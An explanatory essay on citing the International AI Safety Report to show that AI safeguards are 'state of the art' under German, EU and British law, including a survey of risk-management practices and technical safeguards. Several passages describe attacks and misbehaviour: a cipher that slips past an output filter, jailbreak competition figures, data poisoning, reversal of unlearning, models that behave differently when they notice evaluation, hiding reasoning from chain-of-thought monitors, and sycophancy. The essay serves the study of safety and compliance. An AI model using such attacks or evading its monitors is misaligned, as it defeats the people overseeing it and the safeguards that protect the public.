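# The International AI Safety Report as a Reference for the State of the Art in AI Risk Management

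## What the Report is, and what "state of the art" means

The International AI Safety Report is a periodic survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose, and how developers and governments can manage them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and a team of independent researchers writes it with advice from people nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

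Laws and industry codes increasingly make a developer's duties depend on whether its technical safeguards match the "state of the art". A technical safeguard is a measure in or around a model that prevents misuse or malfunction, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. An engineer who has to defend such a filter in a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use) will probably cite the Report, as will a compliance officer who has to defend it to a regulator, because the Report is recent, free and international and has a chapter on managing risk. Whether the citation helps depends on what the Report covers and on what "state of the art" means in the relevant rule. The meaning varies between legal texts, so a filter can meet the standard under one and fall short under another.

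### Mandate, editions and scope

Governments launched the Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The British hosts originally called it a "State of the Science" report. The name matters because the state of science and the state of the art are different standards in German law.

An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. Two Key Updates, short supplements between editions, came out later in 2025. The October update covered capabilities and what they imply for risk, and the November update covered technical safeguards and risk management. The current edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026)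 call it the second edition, so they do not count the interim version as an edition.

*International AI safety report 2026* (2026), a web page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives the Report's publication date as 3 February 2025. This is evidently a slip for 2026, and someone could copy it into a compliance file. The department updated the page on 1 June 2026, and it still describes the February edition as the second major instalment. That edition appears to be the latest as of December 2026, and there is no sign of a third Key Update. Both earlier Key Updates came out in the autumn, so anyone about to cite the Report should first check its website for a newer one.

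Readers could confuse the International AI Safety Report with the *Preliminary Report* that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate United Nations body, published on 1 July 2026. The newer report is neither an edition of the International AI Safety Report nor an update to it. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, but its remit is much wider. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains, including education, the economy, human rights and child safety, with "management, governance and reliability" as the last.

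Chapter 3 of the February 2026 edition, on risk management, is the part that matters to someone defending a safeguard. It is about fifty pages long and opens with the technical and institutional difficulties of managing risk. Section 3.2 then surveys risk management practices, the organisational methods by which a developer identifies, assesses, reduces or governs risk, such as threat modelling (working out in advance how harm could come about) and incident reporting. Section 3.3 covers technical safeguards and monitoring in twelve pages. Section 3.4 covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and section 3.5 covers how society can withstand harms that developers fail to prevent. The November 2025 Key Update covers much of the same ground more briefly.

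After consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the newest edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its risk chapter covers criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, labour markets and human autonomy. The January 2025 edition also addressed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. A company that wants support for its way of reducing discriminatory outputs will therefore do better with the older edition, although citing it is awkward in a file that has to show the current state of the art.

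The February edition also makes no specific policy recommendations and endorses no regulatory approach. So the Report has no normative force of its own, meaning that it cannot by itself create, or help define, a binding duty. Such force would have to come from a statute, code or regulator that refers to it. Its contributors also do not suggest that the field has settled on what good risk management looks like. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword that the world's risk management frameworks are still immature, with few quantitative benchmarks. The edition records that 12 companies published or updated frontier AI safety frameworks in 2025. These are policies in which a developer sets out how it will test its most capable models and what it will do if they reach specified danger levels. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun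 to turn some of the practices into law.

### The three German grades

A legislature that wants safe technology can write a specification into the statute, or it can refer to the level that technology has reached and leave others to determine that level. The *FAQ zur Umsetzung von B3S* from the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, gives the usual reason for the second approach, which is that technology develops faster than legislation.

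The classic account of the options comes from the German Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act required an applicant to take every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The appeal court thought that parliament owed the public a more concrete standard because the reactor involved plutonium. The Constitutional Court disagreed, reasoning that rigid rules would hold back both technical development and the protection of people's rights. It accepted that officials, and judges if someone sues, must then supply the content that the legislature left out. They need evidence to do this, and a survey like the Report is one place to look for it.

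The court distinguished three phrases that a statute can use, each stricter than the one before. Under the least strict, "generally recognised rules of technology", an official need only find out what most practitioners think, but majority opinion lags behind technical development. "State of the art" (*Stand der Technik*) does not require general recognition or practical confirmation, so a better method can count before most firms have adopted it. However, the official must then establish and judge the technical facts without a consensus to rely on. The strictest phrase, used in the Atomic Energy Act, refers to the state of science and technology.

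Sandra Schmitz, a legal scholar at the University of Luxembourg, argues that this scale works for any technology and for EU law as well as German law. In *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*, she describes how a measure moves down the scale as it ages. It starts as scientific knowledge, becomes state of the art around the time it reaches the market, and turns into a generally accepted rule once it has spread. After that it may lose recognition altogether. The borders are blurred, especially the lower one, since someone has to decide when a good product has become an ordinary one.

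The German emissions statute that Schmitz cites defines "state of the art" by the practical suitability of advanced processes, and gives special weight to comparable processes that have already worked in operation. A laboratory result with no sign that it would work with real users would therefore probably not qualify.

Sources disagree somewhat about the top grade. KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art*, from a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, describes it as what is currently technically feasible. Schmitz takes it to cover the latest scientific knowledge, even if nobody can yet put it into practice. The German text of the judgment supports Schmitz, because it requires the authority to refuse the licence if scientists consider a precaution necessary but engineers cannot yet build it. This rule is severe but does not quite demand zero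 risk. The court allowed licensing where nobody could exclude future damage with absolute certainty, provided that the probability was as low as possible, with a lower probability required for graver harm.

Readers of these definitions most often misunderstand the role of cost. Schmitz treats the state of the art as objective, so a firm's limited budget does not change it. Cost is considered afterwards, under separate statutory wording about proportionate or appropriate measures. The European Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive, which KAN summarises, includes cost in the definition. Under the guide, a technical solution is state of the art if it is generally available on the market and uses the most effective means available at the time, at a cost that is reasonable given the price of that kind of machine and the seriousness of the harm. The guide adds that manufacturers cannot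 be expected to adopt solutions still under development.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act uses "state of the art" without defining it. Under Article 8, high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must comply with the Act's requirements, taking into account their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" on AI. KAN notes that the Commission's guide to product rules uses almost the same expression for the level that harmonised European standards can be assumed to reflect. Because standards are consensus documents, Article 8 seems to set a lower bar than the unqualified German *Stand der Technik*, close to what the profession at large accepts. This is an inference from the wording, and a court could read it differently.

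Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations of computation. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the article applies the phrase "state of the art" to the evaluation, not to the mitigation. Read literally, it requires a provider to show that its testing of an output filter is state of the art, but it is less specific about the filter itself.

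The details are in the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary document that providers can use to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider that signs the Code is called a Signatory, but adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk, and three entries in its glossary apply together.

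"Best practice" means the processes and techniques that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best for assessing and mitigating systemic risk at a given time. "State of the art" means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether a provider achieves this through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative than either.

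Signatories commit to "appropriate" safety mitigations. According to the chapter's first recital, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. So proving that a filter matches best practice is usually not enough to show that it is appropriate.

The glossary differs from the older law in two ways that affect what a person has to prove. The first is the size of the group whose opinion counts. Under the German rules of technology, that group is the majority of practitioners in a trade, while under the Code it is the providers of the most advanced models. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations, but they also warned that the computing threshold might capture hundreds of models within a few years. If that happens and the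 Commission doesn't change the threshold, "accepted amongst providers" will refer to a larger and presumably less advanced group.

The other difference concerns research. Under the machinery guide, manufacturers need not adopt anything still under development, whereas the AI Office's glossary definition lists research first and includes governance as well as technology. A method that exists only in a published paper can therefore belong to the state of the art under the Code. The glossary does not specify how close to deployment a method must be before a Signatory has to adopt it, though a measure that cannot work in practice would hardly be "suitable".

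### The British tests

British safety law largely doesn't use the phrase "state of the art". That law is relevant here because the safety case comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, and an author who adopts the format tends to adopt its tests too. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in Great Britain, describes the main statute, the Health and Safety at Work Act, as goal-setting. The Act sets out what those who create a risk must achieve and mostly leaves the method to them, under a general duty to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable".

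The Court of Appeal explained "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, and HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* still relies on the passage. (ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is the specialists' name for the same test.) "Reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The duty-holder weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave a measure out only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A measure is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk.

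Few duty-holders make this calculation from scratch. In the nuclear industry, according to the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, they mostly meet the duty by applying established "relevant good practice" and standards. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as those standards for controlling risk that HSE has judged and recognised as satisfying the law when applied properly to a relevant case. The written sources HSE recognises are its own guidance and Approved Codes of Practice. It may also recognise technical standards, guidance from other government departments or from trade and professional bodies, and unwritten practice that is firmly established in a sector.

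The case for treating the Report as good practice because it is guidance from another department looks weak, even though it is Crown copyright and part of its secretariat is in the UK's AI Security Institute. HSE wants good practice in a form that clearly defines its scope and when it is relevant, and good practice must also weigh the sacrifice against the benefit. The Report is a survey that recommends nothing, so it does neither, though it might help someone find a standard worth recognising.

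Where relevant good practice exists, HSE treats it as a minimum. A duty-holder may do something else but must then show that the risk is no greater. For hazards that could hurt many people in one event, good practice may not be enough, particularly if the circumstances fall partly outside those it was written for. The duty-holder should then follow whatever good practice does apply, consider what other measures would reduce the risk further, and put in place those that are reasonably practicable. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance on hazardous installations, adds that the legal test does not allow a duty-holder to choose a less protective option merely because it is significantly cheaper. Good practice also changes as new technology makes higher standards reasonably practicable.

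The term "best practice" means different things in British and EU texts. HSE usually uses it for a standard above the legal minimum, which a firm may choose to adopt. In the Code, best practice is below the state of the art, and so below what a Signatory will often have to do. A Signatory that writes "our filter follows industry best practice" may therefore be admitting that it falls short of the Code, even though the same sentence would be a modest claim to exceed the legal minimum in HSE's usage.

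Britain's HSE (2025) is also reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 with minor updates in 2003, and refers readers to the National Archives for the old versions. The 1949 test comes from the courts and does not depend on that review, but a safety case that quotes HSE's explanation of the test should give the date of the text.

### One output filter under each test

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A developer runs a second, smaller model that checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks anything that would help someone make a biological weapon. Most competitors have something similar. The filter stops plain requests, but an attacker can get past it by asking for the answer in a simple cipher. One rival has for some months run a better filter that also catches the cipher, but only in its own products. Researchers have published a method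 that stops a further class of attacks but slows the model's answers, and nobody has deployed it.

| Test | What an assessor has to find out | Result for the developer's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology (Germany) | What do most practitioners accept, after trying it in practice? | Passes |
| State of the art (Germany) | What is the most effective method that has shown itself suitable in practice? | Probably fails, because the rival's filter works better |
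| State of the art (EU machinery guide) | What is the most effective method on the market at a reasonable cost? | May pass, because the rival does not sell its filter |
| State of science and technology (Germany) | What precautions does the latest science hold to be necessary? | Fails if science holds that more is necessary, even if nobody can yet build it |
| Article 55 of the AI Act | Do the protocols and tools for testing the model reflect the state of the art? | Depends on whether the developer's testers looked for the cipher attack |
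| Best practice (the Code) | What do providers of the most advanced models accept as best? | Unclear, since one rival's success is not yet acceptance |
| State of the art (the Code) | What is at the forefront of research, governance and technology? | Fails, and the rival's filter may fail too |
| Relevant good practice (Britain) | Has the regulator recognised a standard for such filters? | If it has not, there is nothing to comply with |
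| Reasonably practicable (Britain) | Would the cost of a better filter be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes? | Probably fails, given how many people a biological weapon could kill |

The same filter meets the standard at the top of the table but fails further down, and each standard requires different evidence. For the first row, the developer needs something like a survey of what companies do. For the Code's "best practice", it needs to know what a handful of leading companies accept, which they may not have published. The German state of the art requires comparing the performance of different filters, and the strictest German grade requires a scientific judgement about what is necessary. For the British test, the developer needs to estimate both a risk and a cost. A literature survey may help with the risk but will rarely contain the developer's own costs.

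The table also treats the filter as if it stood alone, but developers usually combine safeguards, an approach called defence-in-depth. They use refusal training, input and output filters, and account monitoring, so that one layer can stop a harm that another misses. A middling filter may therefore be "appropriate" under the Code if the other layers can conclusively rule out what it lets through, though that is hard to show. In Britain, however, the duty-holder must adopt every combination of measures that is reasonably practicable. The developer in the example could install even the best filter and still be in breach if a cheap check on accounts that keep asking about pathogens would have removed much of the remaining risk.

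## Reading the survey of risk management practices

Most of these tests require the developer to find out what others in the field do, and section 3.2 of the February 2026 edition is the natural place to look. In fifteen pages, Bengio and colleagues list 37 risk management practices in four tables, compare the safety frameworks of 12 companies in a fifth, and review the evidence on whether these practices and frameworks work. They recommend none of the practices, so readers have to decide how much weight to give a practice's inclusion in the tables.

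### The four components

Risk identification means finding, recognising and describing risks. Risk analysis and evaluation means determining how large a risk is and comparing it with set criteria to decide whether it is acceptable. Risk mitigation means choosing and implementing controls to reduce the risk. Risk governance means connecting these decisions to the organisation's strategy and assigning responsibility for them. The 37 entries fall under these four components as follows.

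| Component | Entries |
|---|---|
| Identification (7) | Bug bounty programmes, expert consultation, fishbone diagram, forecasting, risk taxonomy, scenario planning, threat modelling |
| Analysis and evaluation (14) | Audits, benchmarks, bowtie method, Delphi method, field-testing, impact assessment, model evaluation, probabilistic risk assessment, red-teaming, risk matrices, risk thresholds or tiers, risk tolerance, safety cases, system safety analysis |
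| Mitigation (9) | Acceptable use policies, access control and user vetting, behaviour or model specification, continuous monitoring, defence-in-depth, ecosystem monitoring, if-then commitments, red lines or prohibitions, release and deployment strategies |
| Governance (7) | Documentation, incident reporting, risk management frameworks, risk register, risk responsibility allocation, transparency reports, whistleblower protection |

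The sorting of practices into stages is partly a matter of convenience, and it has changed between editions. The January 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had a single table of 26 practices in five stages, with safety cases under mitigation. Safety cases are now under analysis and evaluation, which makes more sense because arguing that a system is safe does not make it safer. Anyone who writes that the Report classes safety cases as a mitigation therefore needs to name the edition.

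*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides the process differently. It follows the general standard ISO 31000 and begins with planning, the stage at which an organisation decides how much risk it will accept. The four-part scheme has no planning component, and the criteria for acceptable risk appear only at the point where a risk is compared with them. A developer that copies the four headings into a compliance file could easily forget to record whether it set its criteria before or after the test results came in, which an auditor will want to know.

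### Four entries in detail

Analysts use threat modelling to decide what to test and where to put safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues give a simplified example in which a criminal group with moderate resources wants to extort money from small firms with ransomware. The group uses AI to collect email addresses, generate the malicious software and write convincing phishing messages. The AI saves time and expertise at each step, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often, and the firms lose more money. An analyst who has written out these steps can test how much a model helps with each one.

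Threat modelling has two meanings, however. In cybersecurity, it means looking for threats *to* a system, such as someone stealing a model's parameters. In frontier AI work, it often means looking for threats *from* the system to everyone else, as in the ransomware example. The February 2026 edition mixes the two. Its table defines threat modelling as identifying threats and vulnerabilities to a system, but its examples are of developers anticipating how people might misuse their models. A safety case that cites this entry should specify which analysis the developer did, because neither can replace the other. The entry's only evidence that developers do threat modelling is Meta's and Anthropic's own policy documents.

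In red-teaming, people or automated systems play the attacker and look for ways to make a model misbehave. Unlike a benchmark, which is a standardised test with a fixed set of tasks, a red team can adapt to the system and search for its worst behaviour. The Report notes that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low, because testers often miss bugs, especially when they have little access or few resources. The result also depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. Some researchers doubt that red-teaming gives reliable and reproducible results. The developer with the leaky output filter could truthfully write that it had red-teamed the filter and that the Report lists red-teaming, but its testers would have missed the cipher if they had made only plain requests.

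An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to take specified measures if a model is found to have a specified dangerous capability. In the edition's example, the capability is giving novices meaningful help to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the measures are enhanced security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. In 2025, several developers acted on such commitments by applying stronger safeguards as a precaution, either because their models triggered early warnings or because they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold. Few other entries have such good evidence of use. This evidence suggests that the commitments affected what companies did, but it doesn't show that the extra safeguards prevented any misuse. The commitments also depend on tests to detect the dangerous capability, and Bengio and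 colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and may then behave differently.

Incident reporting means documenting and sharing cases in which AI has directly or indirectly caused harm. Several public platforms, including the AI Incident Database, collect these reports. Ziosi and colleagues compare the AI databases with those in aviation and cybersecurity, and find that the AI databases are not interoperable and that nobody has to contribute to them. This weakness also affects the other 36 practices, because incident reports are one of the main ways to learn whether a practice prevents harm. Bengio and colleagues cite the lack of incident reporting and monitoring as one reason it is hard to assess how much current practices reduce risk.

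### An alphabetical list

Each table lists practices alphabetically, with a short explanation and usually an example from AI. No column shows how well a practice works, how thoroughly a developer has to carry it out, or what it costs. Bengio and colleagues call the tables illustrative and not exhaustive, and under each one they warn that some methods will not suit every developer or deployer because the field is so new.

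Safety engineers, by contrast, usually rank their measures. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, puts inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. Ziosi and colleagues explain that protection built into a product's design is likely to keep working, whereas even a good guard can fail and users may not follow instructions. The Report's mitigation table is alphabetical, so it begins with acceptable use policies, which are rules about what users may do with a model. These look like information for users, the weakest kind of measure in Guide 51's ranking. A developer whose only precaution is such a policy can cite the same table as one that vets and monitors its users.

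The entries differ in what they report about actual use. Several developers have run bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and numerous companies have internal red-teaming practices. Fishbone diagrams are an established way of tracing an accident back to its causes on a branching chart, but the table reports only that researchers have proposed them for AI incidents. The table gives no example from AI for the bowtie method, in which an analyst draws the dangerous event in the middle, its causes and the controls that might prevent it on one side, and its consequences and the controls that might limit them on the other. The January 2025 edition reported that oil companies and governments use this method.

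Later writers can easily lose these distinctions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, summarises the Report's four components under the heading "Current Risk Management Practices". The heading fits the components, but applying it to all 37 entries would misdescribe a few research proposals as things that developers already do.

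### Frontier AI safety frameworks

Bengio and colleagues regard frontier AI safety frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management organisations currently use. The February edition gives a figure of 12 companies for 2025, but its own reference list dates the documents from Magic and Naver to 2024. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) used safer wording in *Second Key Update*, stating that at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, over half of them in 2025.

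The February edition compares the 12 frameworks, showing which risks each company covers, how it divides them into tiers and what it will do at each tier. Most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. A few include other risks, such as unlawful discrimination at scale (Nvidia) and child sexual exploitation (Cohere).

The companies' risk tiers are hard to compare. OpenAI has two and Nvidia has five. At OpenAI, a model in the "high" tier requires security controls and safeguards, and at Microsoft it requires further review and mitigations. But Meta's framework rules out releasing a "high" model, and Naver's rules out deploying one. Magic and xAI base their thresholds on benchmark scores, while Cohere judges the likelihood and severity of harm in context. An assessor who reads that a model is "below the high-risk threshold"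 therefore learns little without the company's definition. These details come from the late 2025 versions of the frameworks, which companies revise often.

Every framework depends on some view of how much risk is acceptable, and the Report's findings are least favourable to developers on this point. The November 2025 Key Update (Bengio et al.) describes a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk, linking a model's capabilities to those levels, and determining which mitigations are appropriate. Many frameworks leave the acceptable level implicit, so readers have to infer it from what the developer does at a threshold, such as restricting access or delaying a release. The February edition does not repeat this finding in the same form, so the Key Update is the source to cite for it.

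In the February edition, Bengio and colleagues also write that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's pre-release decision to accept a risk. They add that the frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. An AI developer usually sets the limit itself, tests its own model against it and decides whether the result is good enough. An auditor can check whether the company followed its framework, but the Report gives no figure against which to check the limit.

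Some companies express their risk tolerance in terms of marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. This is reasonable for a single release. But if each company measures from its rivals' latest models, each increase could look small while the total risk keeps growing, so an assessor should check which baseline the company used.

Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers often leave out the safety margin that the EU Code requires. The margin allows for tests that underestimate a model, capabilities that improve after the assessment, and safeguards that users circumvent. A Signatory that fully follows its own framework could therefore still fall short of the Code.

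There is little outside evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues say this is because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little information, and there are no standardised external audits. Research on earlier voluntary commitments is not very reassuring. In one study cited in the Key Update, companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing their models' weights, the parameters a thief would need to run a copy.

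### Safety cases

The February edition's short entry on safety cases notes that recent research has explored them for frontier AI and that some company frameworks refer to them. Under a typical framework, the developer evaluates the model's capabilities, applies safeguards, and then produces either an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case. A company can therefore have a framework without writing safety cases.

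The Key Update contains more reservations. It reports that adoption is limited and that experts dispute whether safety cases suit general-purpose AI. It cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that took part in the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 reporting scheme. Few of them disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes. The January 2025 edition had also noted that a safety case may leave out important risks. One remedy it mentions is for outside experts to write a "risk case" that reviewers read alongside the developer's argument.

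Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit AI. Engineers designed them for mature technical systems, and they are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case also cannot rule out a risk that nobody has thought of, so relying on one could create a false sense of safety. The best argument for safety cases is that they make a developer state its claims and evidence openly enough for a reviewer to challenge them, which a bare list of practices does not. An author can cite the Report to show that safety cases are a recognised option for frontier AI. The citation does not support the conclusion of any particular safety case, and a well-prepared reviewer may answer it by quoting the Key Update.

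### Whether the practices work

Bengio and colleagues state near the start of section 3.2 that evidence of how well risk management practices work in the real world remains limited. Researchers lack good ways to measure how severe and how common emerging risks are. They also lack data on how well mitigations work outside controlled tests, including for smaller firms, and on whether companies meet their voluntary commitments. The legal requirements are too new for anyone to assess their effects.

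The January 2025 edition described most risk management efforts as not yet validated, standardised or widely used. Since then many more companies have adopted frameworks, so adoption seems to have grown faster than the evidence that they work. Even if the practices work, evidence is hard to get, because an attack that never happens leaves little trace and outsiders see little of the data on how people use these models. But a British duty-holder has to weigh the cost of a measure against the risk it removes, and these tables don't show how much risk each measure removes.

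### What follows from listing or absence

A practice listed in the Report was considered relevant enough to use as an illustration. Because the survey is free and prominent, ignorance of a listed practice is a poor excuse, and a regulator could reasonably ask why a developer had rejected it. "It does not suit our product" may be a good answer, given the warning under each table, but the developer should have reasons to support it.

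Beyond that, the value of a listing depends on what the entry reports about use.

| What the entry reports | Examples | What a citation can support |
|---|---|---|
| Several or many AI developers do it | Bug bounties, red-teaming, if-then commitments | The practice exists among developers, which is relevant to "best practice" in the Code but does not prove that they accept it as the best |
| Some company documents refer to it | Safety cases, risk matrices | Some developers have adopted it at least on paper |
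| Researchers have proposed, adapted or discussed it | Fishbone diagrams, probabilistic risk assessment, ecosystem monitoring | The method exists in research, which alone does not meet the German demand for practical suitability |
| It is well known or common in other fields, with no AI developer named | Bowtie method, risk register | It is an established method, though its value for AI needs separate evidence |

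Even the top row supports only a claim about the type of practice. Red-teaming can mean two testers attacking a model for an afternoon or fifty specialists attacking it for three months. A developer that wants credit for its red-teaming has to show who did it, what access they had, what they tried and what they found.

Absence from the tables is even weaker evidence. The edition covers research published before December 2025, so newer practices are missing. The Report also leaves technical measures such as content filters out of the mitigation table because section 3.3 covers them. The tables omit many standard engineering techniques too. One is fault tree analysis, in which an engineer starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. This technique is included in IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques. A developer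 that has used a fault tree should cite that standard, even though the Report's tables omit the method.

A practice's omission from the table may mean little. The later edition keeps 24 of the 26 practices in the January 2025 edition's table, under the same or similar names, and adds 13 others. It drops "safety by design", which means building safety in from the start, and "safety of the intended function", which requires engineers to show that a system is safe even when it works as intended. Section 3.2 gives no reason for dropping them. It would be odd to read this as a rejection, since Guide 51 ranks inherently safe design first and the Key Update, published between the two editions, still mentions safe-by-design training methods.

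The January 2025 edition also included the British ALARP test among the tools AI developers could borrow from other industries, but Section 3.2 of the newer edition does not mention it. A British duty-holder who relied only on the newer list would miss the test that the courts apply.

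## Reading the survey of technical safeguards

A developer looking for support for an output filter would turn to section 3.3 of the February 2026 edition and section 3.4, on open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues describe 17 technical safeguards there, in three groups: methods for training a safer model, methods for monitoring and controlling it in use, and tools for tracing models and their outputs afterwards. A summary table gives each safeguard two or three sentences, usually with one on its merits and one on its weaknesses. None of the 17 entries contains a measurement, so a reader who wants figures needs the surrounding text, the November 2025 Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, or the original research.

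### How the main safeguards work

A language model learns from a collection of text, so a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing documents before training. Bengio and colleagues consider this filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities. Errors are hard to avoid, though, because the collection is enormous and multilingual, and whether a document is harmful can depend on context. According to the Key Update, filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

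Much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of answer they rate highly. But raters make mistakes and often like flattery, so a model can learn to please them rather than to answer correctly. The February edition gives the example of a model that praises a user's haiku without mentioning that it has the wrong number of syllables.

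In adversarial training, developers construct attacks on their own model and train it to handle them properly. They can train against a failure only after someone has found examples of it. Unlearning is more targeted. Developers train a model further to suppress dangerous knowledge it already has. This also removes legitimate uses of that knowledge, and more training can often restore the knowledge.

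The filter in the earlier example is a classifier, a separate model that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable. An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the answer. Of the safeguards in the table, Bengio and colleagues call only content filtering "very effective". They add that filters need extra computing power and remain vulnerable to some attacks.

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can check it for signs of a harmful plan. This method is useful but not fully reliable. If the developer trains the model on the monitor's objections, the model may learn to leave out the suspicious steps and still produce the unwanted result.

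A watermark is a faint pattern in AI-generated material that a detector can find later, such as a slight bias in word choice or small changes to an image's pixels. It helps people trace a fake picture but does not stop anyone from making one, and a determined person can remove or forge the watermark.

Much of this doesn't carry over to open-weight models. Classifiers and monitors run alongside a model, and someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them. The protection has to be in the weights, where further training can undo it. The developer also cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report one encouraging case, in which OpenAI used some of the newer techniques against tampering in its gpt-oss models and reported that even versions deliberately retrained for harm stayed below its thresholds for high capability.

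Section 3.3 may be most useful to someone applying the EU Code where it describes how widely developers use each method. Developers use adversarial training on almost all of the most advanced models, but in products they have made little use of mathematical proofs of safety or tools for interpreting a model's internal workings. Adversarial training could therefore count as best practice. Interpretability tools and proofs seem more like candidates for the state of the art, if they are mature enough to be suitable at all.

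### Five figures and their origins

The figures that people are most likely to quote are scattered over two documents.

| Figure | In sections 3.3 and 3.4 | In the Key Update | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeed about half the time within ten attempts | Chart only | Yes | Results that AI developers reported for major models |
| Over 60,000 successful attacks | Yes | Yes | A public competition with prizes |
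| 250 malicious documents can compromise a model | No | Yes | One study of data poisoning, the planting of documents in training data |
| Fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning | No | Yes | Six cited papers on retraining models |
| Filtering training data works 10 times better than later defences | Yes | No | One study of fairly small models |

The figure of 250 documents does not appear in section 3.3, so a file that quotes it has to cite the Key Update. The chart behind the ten-attempt figure appears in both the Key Update and the February edition, but the Key Update dates the models from April 2024 to July 2025, and the February edition from May 2024 to August 2025. According to both captions, the data come from the crowd-sourced study by way of the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* from Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the chart compares.

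The poisoning figure of 250 documents is striking because it is an absolute number rather than a share of the training data. In a collection of 250 million documents, it would be one in a million. The Key Update adds that some research finds such attacks need few resources whatever the size of the model, so a developer should not assume that a larger model is safer. But Bengio and colleagues do not give the size of the models or training data in the study, or describe what the compromised models did. The figure is a good reason to check where training data comes from, but it would make a poor safety threshold because no developer could show that fewer than 250 poisoned documents had got through.

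The Report's figure for undoing unlearning, fewer than 100 examples, can't be compared directly with results measured in training steps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in steps, reporting that existing defences against tampering fail within several hundred steps of retraining or fewer. A step is one adjustment of the model's weights, usually based on a batch of examples (16 in that paper's tests), and retraining can use the same example many times. The two figures may therefore describe the same attack, and a developer that reports resistance to 200 steps has not shown that its model beats the Report's figure.

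### What three original papers add

The 60,000 successful attacks were about 3.4% of all attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that ran for about a month in the spring of 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules in 44 simulated deployments, for prizes worth $171,800 in total. A little over 62,000 attempts succeeded.

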